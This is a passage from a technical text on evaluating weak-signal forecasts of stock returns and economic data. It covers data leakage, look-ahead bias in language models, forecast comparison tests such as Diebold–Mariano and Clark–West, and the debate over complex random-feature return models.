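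Ordinary *cross-validation* ignores the order of the data. It divides the cases at random into, say, five groups, and predicts each group with a model trained on the other four. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that this is valid for time series if the model predicts a series only from its own past values and its errors are uncorrelated. Training on a later case then gives the model no information about the error in an earlier one.

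Overlapping outcomes violate this condition, as does a model that leaves out important past values. The result also assumes the process generating the series stays the same. An evaluator can still use cross-validation to choose settings from the data before each forecast origin and test the chosen model on later data. The tournament's random split of trading days works this way.

### Other ways the future leaks in

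Preparing the data can leak future information into a forecast before a model is fitted. For example, researchers often rescale variables by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If they calculate these from the full sample, a forecast for 2005 will use information from the 2008 crisis. The effect can be as large as a weak signal. Forecasting each of 240 test months with the average return over those same months gives an expected R² of about 0.4% compared with forecasting the true long-run average. Recalculating the scaling at each forecast origin, using only data available by then, prevents this leak.

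Economic data create a further problem because statistical agencies revise them for years. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, used an archive of every published version of several US series to forecast inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. They ran eight models twice, once on the figures available at the time and once on today's revised figures, with just over 200 forecasts per horizon. The difference in accuracy was small for most models. Only one difference was statistically significant, and they consider it a numerical anomaly.

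However, revisions can distort results even when their effect is not statistically significant. At 12 months, a linear regression with nine predictors had an R² of 31% on revised data and −3% on real-time data, measured against a forecast of no change in inflation. The revised data made a useless model look good, but the test could not establish the difference because so many of the outcomes overlapped.

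Revisions also changed which predictors seemed to matter. The PCE price index moved a random forest's 3-month forecasts by an average of 0.78 percentage points with revised data, compared with 0.04 with real-time data. Agyekum and Obese conclude that the model's reliance on this index came largely from hindsight. Their conclusion may be too strong, because they also report revisions to annual PCE inflation of up to 11 percentage points. New price data is unlikely to explain revisions that large, but a change in the index's base year could if the calculation mixed old and new units.

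Another reason for caution about their 12-month results is that the description of the evaluation does not specify a gap to exclude training cases whose outcomes were still unknown when the forecast was made. The best model's real-time R² rose from −16% at 3 months to 63% at 12 months. Either a missing gap or a real advantage at longer horizons could produce this rise.

Researchers can also use hindsight in choosing their predictors or their sample. The tournament study used 94 company characteristics from a 2020 paper to forecast returns from 1990, when an investor would not have had that list. Audrino and Chassot began with 6,061 stocks and kept the 1,445 present throughout nearly nine years of data, though nobody could have known in 2015 which stocks would last. This probably matters less for their comparison of models, which all used the same stocks, than for the accuracy an investor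 could expect.

### Language models that may remember the outcome

Pretrained language models make leaks harder to detect, because developers train them on text written over many years. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about a government loan to Kodak. Text written later probably includes reports that the share price soared, so a model trained on it can "predict" the rise from memory. This is called *look-ahead bias*, and it is closely related to benchmark contamination, where test questions appear in the training text.

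An evaluator must therefore track both the date of the latest input and the date of the latest training data. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast for January 2010 that uses returns only up to December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data up to 2015. Restricting the inputs does not remove what the model learned from the later years.

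Measurements of the effect differ widely. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared language models on 61,000 news headlines about individual companies. When a model's training data covered the outcome period, a one-standard-deviation increase in its prediction was associated with a return 0.264 percentage points higher.

Chen and colleagues found that models pretrained on numerical stock returns mostly made worse forecasts when their training data included the future. For each US forecast, they compared a model trained only on earlier data with models whose training data extended past the forecast origin. The models with later data had larger errors in 18 of 20 combinations of model and forecast horizon, possibly because patterns from later markets fit earlier ones poorly. A language model can learn from news articles what happened to a particular company, whereas a model trained on numbers may retain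 only general patterns. Chen and colleagues stress that using future data is still a violation even if it makes the forecasts worse.

Economic forecasts offer too few observations to show clearly whether a language model's errors change when it could have known the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used language models' readings of US Federal Reserve statements and minutes to forecast economic growth. The errors of models that could have known the outcome differed by a few percent from those of models that could not. The difference would have had to be 8.8% to 13.1% for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

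They therefore also tested memory directly, by giving each model a date and asking whether US growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by the probability that a model ranked a randomly chosen high-growth quarter above a low-growth one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. Some models that could not have seen most of the outcomes still scored up to 0.64, because their general assumptions about dates and eras happened to match the outcomes. A score above 0.5 can therefore wrongly suggest that a model remembers the data. However, six of seven modern models scored significantly higher than a set of models trained only on text from before each year in question.

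Telling a model to ignore later events is unreliable. Arunkumar and colleagues cite evidence that models recall economic data even when told to respect an earlier cutoff.

A better remedy is to train separate models on text up to successive dates. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one such family, and *DatedGPT* provides twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. To forecast an outcome in 2018, an evaluator would use the model whose training text ends at the close of 2017.

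The cutoffs are only as reliable as the dates on the training text. A web page first published in 2012 may contain a paragraph added in 2016. *SciTBERT* (2026) handles this by dating each text to the latest time at which someone could have written it. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks for errors by asking models to name US presidents elected after their cutoffs. A model with a 1999 cutoff got none of the five later elections right. This check would catch a serious leak, but it can't rule out knowledge of less famous events.

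Dated models are also small. The *DatedGPT* models have 1.3 billion parameters, and those Arunkumar and colleagues used for forecasting have about 1.55 billion. If one of them forecasts badly, a larger model might still do well without having the outcome in its training data.

Live question sets avoid the problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, introduced in 2024, regularly collects new questions from prediction markets and data series, records models' forecasts and scores them once the answers are known. This works even for models whose training data are secret. However, the answers take time to arrive, and the wait is especially long for weak signals because they require many outcomes. Models that enter at different times may also face questions of different difficulty, which a fair comparison has to take into account. Once the answers are public,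 the old questions are no longer a safe test for newly trained models.

### Rerunning the whole test

A rolling test can follow all these rules and still reuse its test data. Suppose a researcher, disappointed by the result, changes the window from 20 years to 15 and runs the test again on the same returns. At each forecast origin, the new model is still fitted only to past data, but the researcher chose its window after seeing how the earlier version did over the whole period. After 20 such runs, the best score has the same kind of selection bias as the best score among 20 models on any other test set.

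The tournament avoids part of this bias because it chooses between its candidates at each origin using only earlier data. Its score therefore reflects the times it chooses badly. But people designed the tournament and its list of candidates after the test period had ended, and any change they made in response to the results would use the same history again.

The evaluator can keep the last few years out of every rerun and use them only once, after fixing the whole procedure. The result is unbiased but, for a weak signal, very noisy. Over five held-out years of monthly returns, a real predictor with an R² of 0.5% has an expected t-statistic of only about 0.55, far too small to distinguish from luck.

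## Testing whether one forecast is better than another

A rolling test produces two series of errors, one from the model and one from the baseline. If the model's average error is lower, the difference may still be due to chance. Three standard tests check for this. Their formulas are similar, but they test different hypotheses and often give different results when the signal is weak.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

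In 1995 the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed a test that needs only the outcomes and the two sets of forecasts. The test works as follows for squared error, where $y_t$ is the outcome, $b_t$ is the baseline forecast and $f_t$ is the model forecast.

1. For each of the $P$ test months, calculate the *loss differential*, $d_t = (y_t-b_t)^2-(y_t-f_t)^2$. It is positive when the model came closer.
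2. Take the average, $\bar d$.
3. Estimate the standard error of $\bar d$.
4. Divide $\bar d$ by its standard error. A ratio beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Step 3 is the hard one. For forecasts one month ahead, successive differentials are often close to uncorrelated, and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{P}$. Forecasts made every month for the following 12 months overlap, so one unexpected crash affects 12 differentials in a row. For forecasts $h$ months ahead, the standard error is therefore

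$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{P}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)}$$

where $\hat\gamma_k$ is the estimated covariance between differentials $k$ months apart. If the correlation falls steadily from one to zero over 12 months, the correct standard error is about 3.5 times the naive one.

A small-sample correction from 1997 multiplies the ratio by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. With 60 test months, this lowers the ratio by less than 1% for one-month forecasts but by 19% for 12-month forecasts. It can't rescue every case. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that for forecasts several steps ahead the sum in brackets is frequently negative, which leaves no standard error at all. They examine alternatives,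 including variance estimators that are always positive.

*Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) used the test to compare six models of Canadian inflation. One month ahead, a simple linear model that uses only past inflation significantly beat all the machine-learning models. Six and twelve months ahead, two models built from decision trees had RMSEs roughly 30–75% lower than those of the linear models. But the data cover 172 months, which contain only 14 separate 12-month periods even before setting any aside for training. The 12-month forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

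### Why a larger model starts behind

Weak-signal research usually compares *nested models*, where the smaller model is a special case of the larger. For example, a regression of returns on the dividend yield forecasts the past average return if its slope is zero. Nested models are a problem for the test because the larger model's score includes the error from estimating the slope, even if the true slope is zero.

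Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show the cost with a little algebra. Let $e_t = y_t - b_t$ be the baseline's error and $g_t = f_t - b_t$ the gap between the two forecasts. Then

$$d_t = 2e_t g_t - g_t^2$$

If the extra predictor is useless, the gap between the two forecasts is uncorrelated with the baseline's error, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive. The larger model is therefore expected to forecast worse, even though the two models would be identical if their coefficients were known.

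In a simulation of monthly S&P 500 returns, Clark and West added a useless predictor to the larger model, fitted it on rolling 120-month windows and tested it on 720 months. Its squared error averaged 0.24 higher than the smaller model's, a difference equal to 1.3% of the variance of returns. A real signal with an R² of 0.5% would be too small to offset that. Across 48 simulated settings without any signal, a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 10% had a median rate of 0.8%, and a test this strict also misses most real signals.

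If the extra predictor in the larger of two nested models is useless, the models' forecasts converge as the training data grow. The differential and its spread then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, deal with this by adding a random perturbation to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio, so researchers don't need to test first whether their models overlap.

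### The Clark–West adjustment

Clark and West add the cost of estimation back to the differential:

$$a_t = d_t + g_t^2 = 2e_t g_t$$

The evaluator divides the average of $a_t$ by its standard error to get the Clark–West statistic, and rejects the baseline in a one-sided test at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 1.645. The adjusted differential $a_t$ is positive whenever the model departs from the baseline in the same direction as the outcome. Multiplying all the departures by the same positive factor doesn't change the statistic, so a forecaster who triples them will get the same Clark–West statistic but a much worse out-of-sample R².

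With the adjustment, the false positive rate was between 5% and 10% in all 48 settings, with a median of 8%, against a target of 10%. The adjusted test also detected real signals more often than the unadjusted test. In one setting with 360 test months, the detection rates were 19% and 3%. The slope and variances listed for this simulation imply an R² of about 0.2%, which fits the low detection rates much better than the paper's stated figure of about 5%.

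The statistic is only approximately normal. Clark and West do not formally prove that the usual critical values are safe. They rely on 400 sets of simulated critical values, nearly all of which support using the usual ones. The theory covers linear regressions, and they warn that parts of it may not extend to nonlinear models. An evaluator who applies the adjustment to a neural network should therefore simulate the whole procedure on data without a signal to see how often it rejects the null hypothesis.

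They also tried the test on real data. For monthly S&P 500 returns from 1964 to 2004, they compared the past average with a regression on the dividend-price ratio. For quarterly US economic growth from 1985 to 2004, the baseline used only the previous quarter's growth, and the larger model added an index of economic activity.

| Forecast and training window | Baseline's squared error | Larger model's squared error | Adjusted ratio |
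|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, rolling | 18.92 | 19.57 | 0.04 |
| Stock returns, expanding | 18.91 | 19.14 | 1.17 |
| Economic growth, rolling | 3.89 | 3.93 | 2.07 |
| Economic growth, expanding | 3.80 | 3.67 | 2.07 |

In the third row, the larger model's forecasts were slightly worse than the baseline's, yet the adjusted test gives good evidence that the activity index helps to predict growth. Both results can be right, because a predictor can contain useful information even when a regression on 67 quarters of data estimates its effect too poorly to improve the forecasts.

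### Testing the whole forecasting method

Someone who has to forecast next quarter can't subtract the error that comes from estimating the model. For this forecaster, Giacomini and White's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003) treats the model, the way of fitting it and the training window as one *forecasting method*, and tests whether it has a lower error than another.

In its simplest form, their calculation is the unadjusted Diebold–Mariano ratio, but the justification is different. If the training window has a fixed maximum length, the coefficients remain noisy however many test months accumulate, so the two forecasts never converge and the ratio is approximately normal even for nested models. This argument does not apply to expanding windows. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, add that the ratio can go wrong when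 researchers estimate the models only once, on a fixed sample, so they recommend rolling windows.

Giacomini and White also propose a more ambitious version, which asks whether anything known today predicts which forecast will be closer. The evaluator picks $q$ such variables, for example the latest differential and an indicator of recession, and puts them in a vector $h_t$. If nothing in $h_t$ helps, the products $Z_{t+1} = h_t d_{t+1}$ average zero. For one-step forecasts, the test statistic is

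$$P\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average product and $\hat\Omega$ estimates the variance of the products. The evaluator compares it with a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom. If the test rejects, a regression of past differentials on $h_t$ can suggest which method to use next. Adding irrelevant variables to $h_t$ makes the test less likely to detect anything.

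*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis behind this version can't be true with a rolling window. A result in Giacomini and White shows that two different forecasts have the same expected squared error on a given date only if the true expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. The hypothesis requires this on every date, which is so implausible that the evaluator learns little from rejecting it. This objection applies less to the simpler version, because two methods can have equal errors on average without having equal errors every month.

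| Test | Question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | Were these forecasts more accurate than luck can explain? | Someone comparing finished forecasts, such as those in a survey |
| Clark–West | Does the extra predictor contain a signal? | A researcher studying what moves returns |
| Giacomini–White | Does this method, with this window, forecast better? | Someone who will use the method |

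A real predictor with an R² of 0.5% has an expected out-of-sample R² of about −0.3% when the model is trained on a ten-year window. With enough test data, the Clark–West test would detect the signal, and the Giacomini–White test would show that the baseline is more accurate. The Clark–West result alone therefore does not support a claim that the model forecasts better than the baseline.

### How many months a weak signal needs

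The *power* of a test is its probability of detecting a signal that exists. Power is easiest to calculate for a forecaster who knows the predictable part of returns exactly. Subtract the long-run average from every return, so that the baseline is a forecast of zero, and scale returns to have a variance of 1. Each return is then $y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the forecast $x_t$ has a variance of 0.005 and the shock $\varepsilon_t$ a variance of 0.995. The two differentials are

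$$d_t = (x_t+\varepsilon_t)^2 - \varepsilon_t^2 = x_t^2 + 2x_t\varepsilon_t$$

$$a_t = d_t + x_t^2 = 2x_t^2 + 2x_t\varepsilon_t$$

The mean of $d_t$ is 0.005 and the mean of $a_t$ is 0.010. Nearly all the spread comes from the term $2x_t\varepsilon_t$, which appears in both, so each has a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{0.005} = 0.1414$.

For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the true mean must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors above zero. The number of months required is therefore

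$$\text{plain: } \left(\frac{2.80\times 0.1414}{0.005}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}300 \qquad\quad \text{adjusted: } \left(\frac{2.80\times 0.1414}{0.010}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}570$$

The plain comparison requires over 520 years of data, and the adjusted one about 131 years. A one-sided test, which Clark and West recommend, would reduce the adjusted figure to about 103 years. Campbell and Thompson's stock returns begin in 1871, so the record now covers about 155 years. That is enough for the adjusted test only if the signal has been constant since 1871 and the forecaster needs no training data.

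The adjustment cuts the requirement by three quarters, even though this forecaster has no estimation error to remove, because it changes the average that a useless forecast would get. A useless forecast that varies as much as the real one would have an average plain differential of −0.005 and an average adjusted differential of zero. A real signal raises either average by 0.010, but the plain test counts only the part above zero, which is half the rise.

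With 600 test months, the adjusted test has a power of 41%, compared with 14% for the plain test. If the forecaster must estimate the slope from a 20-year rolling window, the expected improvement in squared error falls to about 0.08% of the variance of returns, and a plain comparison would need hundreds of thousands of months to detect it. Failure to beat the baseline significantly is therefore almost no evidence against a signal this weak.

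### Choosing the split date afterwards

Every out-of-sample test needs a start date. With 600 months of data and at least 60 on each side of that date, there are almost 500 possible choices. A predictor that worked in the 1970s and failed later can look successful if testing starts in 1970 and useless if it starts in 1980.

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, report that for simple linear regressions, searching for the most favourable date to start the test period can raise the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test above 20%. Neighbouring dates share most of their test months, so the search does much less harm than 500 unrelated tries would. Readers of a published test usually cannot tell whether anyone searched.

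The simplest remedy is to fix the split date before seeing any results, for a reason unrelated to the predictor, such as the minimum training period the model needs. Another is to run the test for every split date or window length in a stated range, publish all the results and use critical values that account for the search. Readers can then see whether the predictor beats the baseline for only a few dates.

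### The case for testing in-sample

Splitting the data also wastes some of it. The economists Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argue that an ordinary regression test on the full sample is a more powerful way to check whether a predictor has any signal than a test on split data. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) says that he designed his own test to compare forecasts, and that full-sample methods are simpler and more compelling for comparing models.

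Holding out data for testing reduces power. With 720 months of returns and a predictor with an R² of 0.5%, a regression on all the months has an expected t-statistic of about 1.9 and a power of 48%. If the researcher keeps the last 360 months for testing, even the Clark–West test has a power of at most 27%, and less when the slope has to be estimated.

The usual argument for out-of-sample tests is that in-sample tests are more likely to make a useless model look good when researchers try many models. Hansen and Timmermann simulated researchers who pick the best model from a pool of useless predictors. With 25 predictors in the pool, an in-sample test at the 5% level found a "significant" model more than 70% of the time. In-sample, a single combination of four predictors had a 5% chance of beating the baseline by a certain margin. To have the same chance of reaching that margin out of sample,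 a researcher had to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a pool of 20.

They again attribute this to estimation error. Fitting $k$ useless coefficients improves the in-sample fit but worsens the out-of-sample fit by the same expected amount. This out-of-sample penalty protects against choosing a model that was only lucky, but Hansen and Timmermann point out that the Clark–West adjustment removes it, which weakens the argument for testing out of sample. The protection is also weaker when the training period is much longer than the test period, because the coefficients are then more precise and the penalty is smaller.

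Giacomini and White instead argue that Inoue and Kilian's reasoning applies to population coefficients that stay fixed over time. Forecasters care about future errors, and relationships between economic variables shift as laws, technology and measurement change. An out-of-sample test can reveal that a predictor stopped working, while a full-sample regression may average the good and bad years together.

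The choice between a full-sample and an out-of-sample test depends mostly on how the researcher found the predictor. If theory suggested one predictor in advance and the relationship is plausibly stable, the full-sample test is better at finding a weak signal. After a long search, that test's nominal error rate is a poor guide to its actual error rate. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, and note that a model with good out-of-sample results and a poor in-sample fit is more likely to be spurious.

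### Sharpe ratios after machine learning

Estimation error also affects the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that trades on the forecasts. The usual standard error for that ratio does not account for how the forecasts, and therefore the trades, would have differed with a different training sample.

*Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (November 2026) aims to measure the Sharpe ratio that a trading rule would have if the investor knew the true expected return conditional on the model's inputs. Like the Clark–West question, this concerns the information in the inputs rather than the performance of one fitted model. An investor who wants to know how a particular model will perform needs a different test.

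The correction is simplest for an investor who holds the market in proportion to a forecast $\hat\mu_t$. If the market's excess return is $r_t$, the profit is $\hat\mu_t r_t$. With a true expected return of $\mu_t$, the expected profit is $\hat\mu_t\mu_t$, whereas the investor with perfect knowledge would expect $\mu_t^2$. The method replaces the profit with

$$\hat\mu_t r_t - \hat\mu_t(\hat\mu_t - r_t) = 2\hat\mu_t r_t - \hat\mu_t^2$$

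whose expected value is $\mu_t^2 - (\hat\mu_t-\mu_t)^2$. The forecast error now enters only as a square, so small errors matter much less. If the true expected return is 0.5% and the forecast is 0.6%, the uncorrected figure is 20% too high and the corrected one 4% too low. The method makes a similar correction to the average squared profit, from which it calculates the volatility. It always fits the forecasts on data from before the months it evaluates.

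For this trading rule, the corrected profit equals the plain loss differential against a forecast of zero, so it has the same weakness when the signal is small. In a regression on 20 years of monthly market returns with a true R² of 0.5%, the squared forecast error averages about 83% of the variance of the signal, and the corrected profit would miss most of the predictor's value. The method needs the squared forecast error to be negligible, which is easier to achieve with data on thousands of stocks.

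In simulations with 360 test months, a conventional test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true Sharpe ratio of a market-timing strategy in 7% to 54% of cases, compared with 4.5% to 7.4% for the corrected test. The conventional test got worse as the number of stocks rose from 50 to 500, because adding stocks averages out the noise in the index return but not the part of the forecast error that all the stocks share.

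The paper then applied nine forecasting methods to US stocks from 1987 to 2021. For strategies that time the S&P 500, the Sharpe ratio was significantly different from zero for all nine methods under the conventional test, but for only six under the corrected test. The estimates hardly changed in the three cases that lost significance. For a neural network with two hidden layers, the annual Sharpe ratio went from 0.492 to 0.487, but its standard error rose from 0.196 to 0.273. A Sharpe ratio above zero is also a weak standard for market timing, since holding the index had a Sharpe ratio of 0.608.

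One portfolio bought the stocks with the highest forecasts from a network with one hidden layer and bet against those with the lowest. Its corrected Sharpe ratio was 2.17, which exceeded the index's by 5.7 standard errors. When the forecasts came from a network with five hidden layers and the same inputs, the corrected ratio was −0.08. In theory both figures estimate the same quantity, so at least one network's forecasts were probably too inaccurate for the correction to work.

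## Checking what a flexible model has learned

A significant result on unseen data is evidence that a forecast worked, but not that it worked for the reason its designers give. Anyone who plans to rely on it needs to know why it worked, because a rule that happened to suit one period may fail in the next. A dispute about forecasting the US stock market shows how researchers can check the designers' explanation.

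### Forecasting the market from 12 months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict returns much better than simple models do. In their test, described in the slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, they forecast the monthly return of a US stock index from 15 variables, including interest rates, inflation, the dividend-price ratio and the previous month's market return. The data run from 1926 to 2020.

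They built as many as 12,000 *random features* from these variables. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15 variables. A linear regression on enough such features can approximate almost any smooth relationship. They fitted the regression to only 12 months of data at a time and took a position in the index proportional to the forecast.

With 12,000 coefficients and 12 returns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The simplest version of the method uses the set with the smallest sum of squares, and other versions add a penalty that shrinks the coefficients further. In theory, the method does worst when the number of features equals the number of months, because only one set of coefficients then fits exactly and it is very erratic. Adding more features allows exact fits with smaller coefficients and also approximates the true relationship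 better. Kelly and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the Sharpe ratio therefore keeps rising as the model grows.

Their results followed this pattern. The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and their *alpha*, the average return that market exposure does not explain, had a t-statistic of 2.9. The strategy also held almost no shares going into 14 of 15 recessions, which Kelly and colleagues describe as something the machine learned. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere* (2022), they report that larger models did better in every asset class they studied.

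This is surprising because estimating even one slope from only 12 months of data adds about 17 times as much squared error as a signal this weak, with an R² of 0.5%, can remove.

### A weighted average of recent returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the strategy made money without learning anything useful from its training data. Let each row of the matrix $Z$ hold the features for one training month, let $r$ hold the 12 training returns, and let $z_t$ hold the current features. With more features than months, the forecast without a penalty is

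$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_t'\,r, \qquad w_t' = z_t'Z'(ZZ')^{-1}$$

The 12 weights in $w_t$ are the coefficients from a regression of the current features on those of the training months. Roughly speaking, a month gets more weight the more it resembles the present. With thousands of features, the similarity between the current variables $x_t$ and those of $k$ months earlier is close to

$$\exp\left(-2\,\lVert x_t - x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right)$$

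This falls quickly with distance. It is 0.61 for two months that are 0.5 apart and 0.14 for two months that are 1 apart.

With decades of training data, the method would find past months with similar interest rates and share valuations, and average the returns that followed them. But with a 12-month window, the most similar months are usually the latest ones, because variables such as the dividend-price ratio change slowly. The forecast is then high when the market has recently risen, so trading on it is a *momentum* strategy. When the variables are volatile, even recent months look dissimilar, so their weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions.

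Every linear regression forecast is a weighted sum of past returns, so describing a model's forecast that way is not in itself a criticism. Nagel argues that slow-moving variables and a short window produce momentum weights whether or not returns have any momentum.

To test this explanation, Nagel wrote a rule with no random features at all:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \frac{0.05}{\hat\sigma_x^2}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}$$

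Here $\hat\sigma_x^2$ is the average variance of the 15 variables over the past 12 months. The latest return gets a weight of 12/78, the one before it 11/78, and so on. The rule's alpha had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-feature model. After Nagel controlled for the rule's returns, the model's alpha fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell to 0.9. The rule also cut its positions before recessions, simply because the variables became more volatile.

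Nagel designed the rule after seeing how the large model behaved, and tested it on the same historical data. The rule's t-statistic of 3.7 is therefore weak evidence that volatility-scaled momentum will work in future, but much better evidence about where the large model's returns came from.

### Placebo tests on returns and predictors

A *placebo test* runs the whole procedure on data altered to remove or reverse the claimed signal. If the score doesn't change, the signal did not produce it. Nagel ran two such tests.

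For one of them, he changed the returns so that rises tended to precede falls:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \xi_t - 0.2\,\xi_{t-1} - 0.2\,\xi_{t-2}$$

The random shocks $\xi_t$ have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points a month, roughly twice the market's. A method that learned from these data should bet on reversals or stay out of the market.

For the other test, he kept the real returns and rebuilt the predictors. He forecast each variable from its own previous value, recorded the monthly surprises, and tossed a coin to decide whether to flip the sign of each one. He then rebuilt the variable from the altered surprises. This *wild bootstrap* keeps each variable's persistence and the timing of its volatile periods. It removes any information about returns carried by the signs of the surprises, including any in the products of two variables' surprises.

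The table gives each strategy's *information ratio*, which is alpha divided by the standard deviation of the returns that the market does not explain. T-statistics are in brackets.

| Data | 12,000 features | Nagel's simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real returns and predictors | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Predictors rebuilt with random signs | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

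On the reversing returns, the large model kept following a momentum strategy and lost money. Its t-statistic of −1.8 is just short of conventional significance, and an evaluator would do better to repeat the exercise on many simulated series. With the rebuilt predictors, the model kept about 90% of its information ratio, even though most of the predictors' information about returns was gone. Nagel concedes that some information may remain in the timing of volatility, which the test is designed to preserve.

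Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, ran a placebo test with the opposite outcome. According to Nagel, they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that had the same persistence but constant volatility, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel's explanation also predicts this failure, because constant volatility removes the volatility scaling. The result therefore supports their case against plain momentum but not against Nagel's explanation. A placebo test can distinguish between two explanations only if it removes something that one depends on while keeping what the other depends on.

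### Averaging over random draws

The forecast also depends on which random weights are drawn to create the features. Kelly and colleagues calculated performance separately for 1,000 draws and averaged the results. Nagel reports an objection by the economist Jonathan Berk that no investor could have earned these average Sharpe ratios. An investor can trade on the forecast from one draw or on the average of the 1,000 forecasts, and the average ratio is only the expected result for one draw picked at random.

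For squared error, the difference is easy to calculate. If $f_m$ is the forecast from draw $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average of all $M$ forecasts, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y-f_m)^2 = (y-\bar f)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$$

If the forecasts typically differ from their average by 0.5 percentage points and returns have a volatility of 5%, the last term is 1% of the return variance. Averaging the forecasts before scoring them would then raise R² by one percentage point, twice the size of the real signal in earlier examples.

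This affects small models most, because forecasts from a handful of random features vary a lot between draws, while 12,000 features give nearly the same forecast every time. Daniel Buncic, another critic, averaged the forecasts before measuring performance and found that performance no longer rose with the number of features. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. That description is fair, but it gives no reason to put 12,000 features into one regression.

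Buncic also objected that the regressions had no constant term. In *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, Coqueret and Laguerre (2026) summarise his finding, and a similar one by Guo and colleagues, that performance falls as the model grows when a constant is included. However, a constant fitted to 12 months reflects the average return over those months, so adding one complicates the comparison by giving even the smallest model a momentum forecast.

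In Coqueret and Laguerre's own tests, the strategy's returns varied widely by period. With the original settings, it returned an average of 4% a month over the full sample, but 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 7% in 2005–2019. Nagel, who subtracts the part of the return due to market exposure, finds that almost all the gains had come by the 1970s. The two studies measure different things, but neither found steady profits.

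### The same method on exchange rates

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Virtue or Mirage?*, Kilic (2025) used a model with 12,000 random features to forecast the monthly exchange rates of eight currencies against the US dollar. The inputs were three sets of economic variables, such as interest rates, inflation and output. Kilic compared the complex model with an ordinary linear regression and with a forecast of no change, which has been hard to beat in this field since the 1980s. Eight currencies and three sets of inputs give 24 comparisons for each training window.

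| Training window | Complex model beat linear regression | Complex model beat no change | Linear regression beat no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 60 months | 9 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| 120 months | 3 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

The counts refer to squared error. A linear regression that estimates up to seven coefficients from 12 months of data forecasts very poorly. The complex model did better, mainly because a heavy penalty kept its forecasts close to zero, and the no-change forecast, which is exactly zero, did better still. If Kilic had compared the models only with each other, the 12-month results would have looked like strong evidence that complexity helps.

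The Clark–West test, which assesses whether the predictors contain information rather than whether the forecasts are better, gave slightly more favourable results for the complex model. With 12-month windows, it favoured the complex model over a no-change forecast at the 10% level in 4 of 24 cases. With 120-month windows and the broadest set of variables, it favoured the linear regression for five of the eight currencies and the complex model for none. Kilic used one fixed penalty throughout, so a better-chosen penalty might have helped the complex model, especially in the longer windows.

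### The case for the complex model

Kelly and Malamud posted their answer in July 2025 and revised it in November. They maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings.

Their best argument is that the number of features exaggerates how flexible the model is. They distinguish *nominal complexity*, the number of features per training month, from *effective complexity*, which accounts for how much the method shrinks the coefficients. All 12,000 features come from the same 15 variables, and shrinkage keeps their coefficients small, so the model behaves like a much smaller one, which might learn something from a short sample.

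This weakens one of Nagel's supporting arguments. He calculates that 12 months of data on 12,000 unrelated predictors could give a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.02 a year, or 0.10 if returns contained no noise. The ratio is so low because 12 observations reveal at most 12 of the 12,000 directions in which the predictors can vary. The real features are strongly related, so the true limit could be higher.

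The theory also still holds, and Nagel agrees that a large, suitably penalised model will often beat an arbitrary small one. The dispute is over whether this model learned anything about the 15 variables from 12 months of returns, and on that question the evidence favours Nagel. Rebuilding the variables with random signs hardly affected performance, and lower effective complexity does not explain why.

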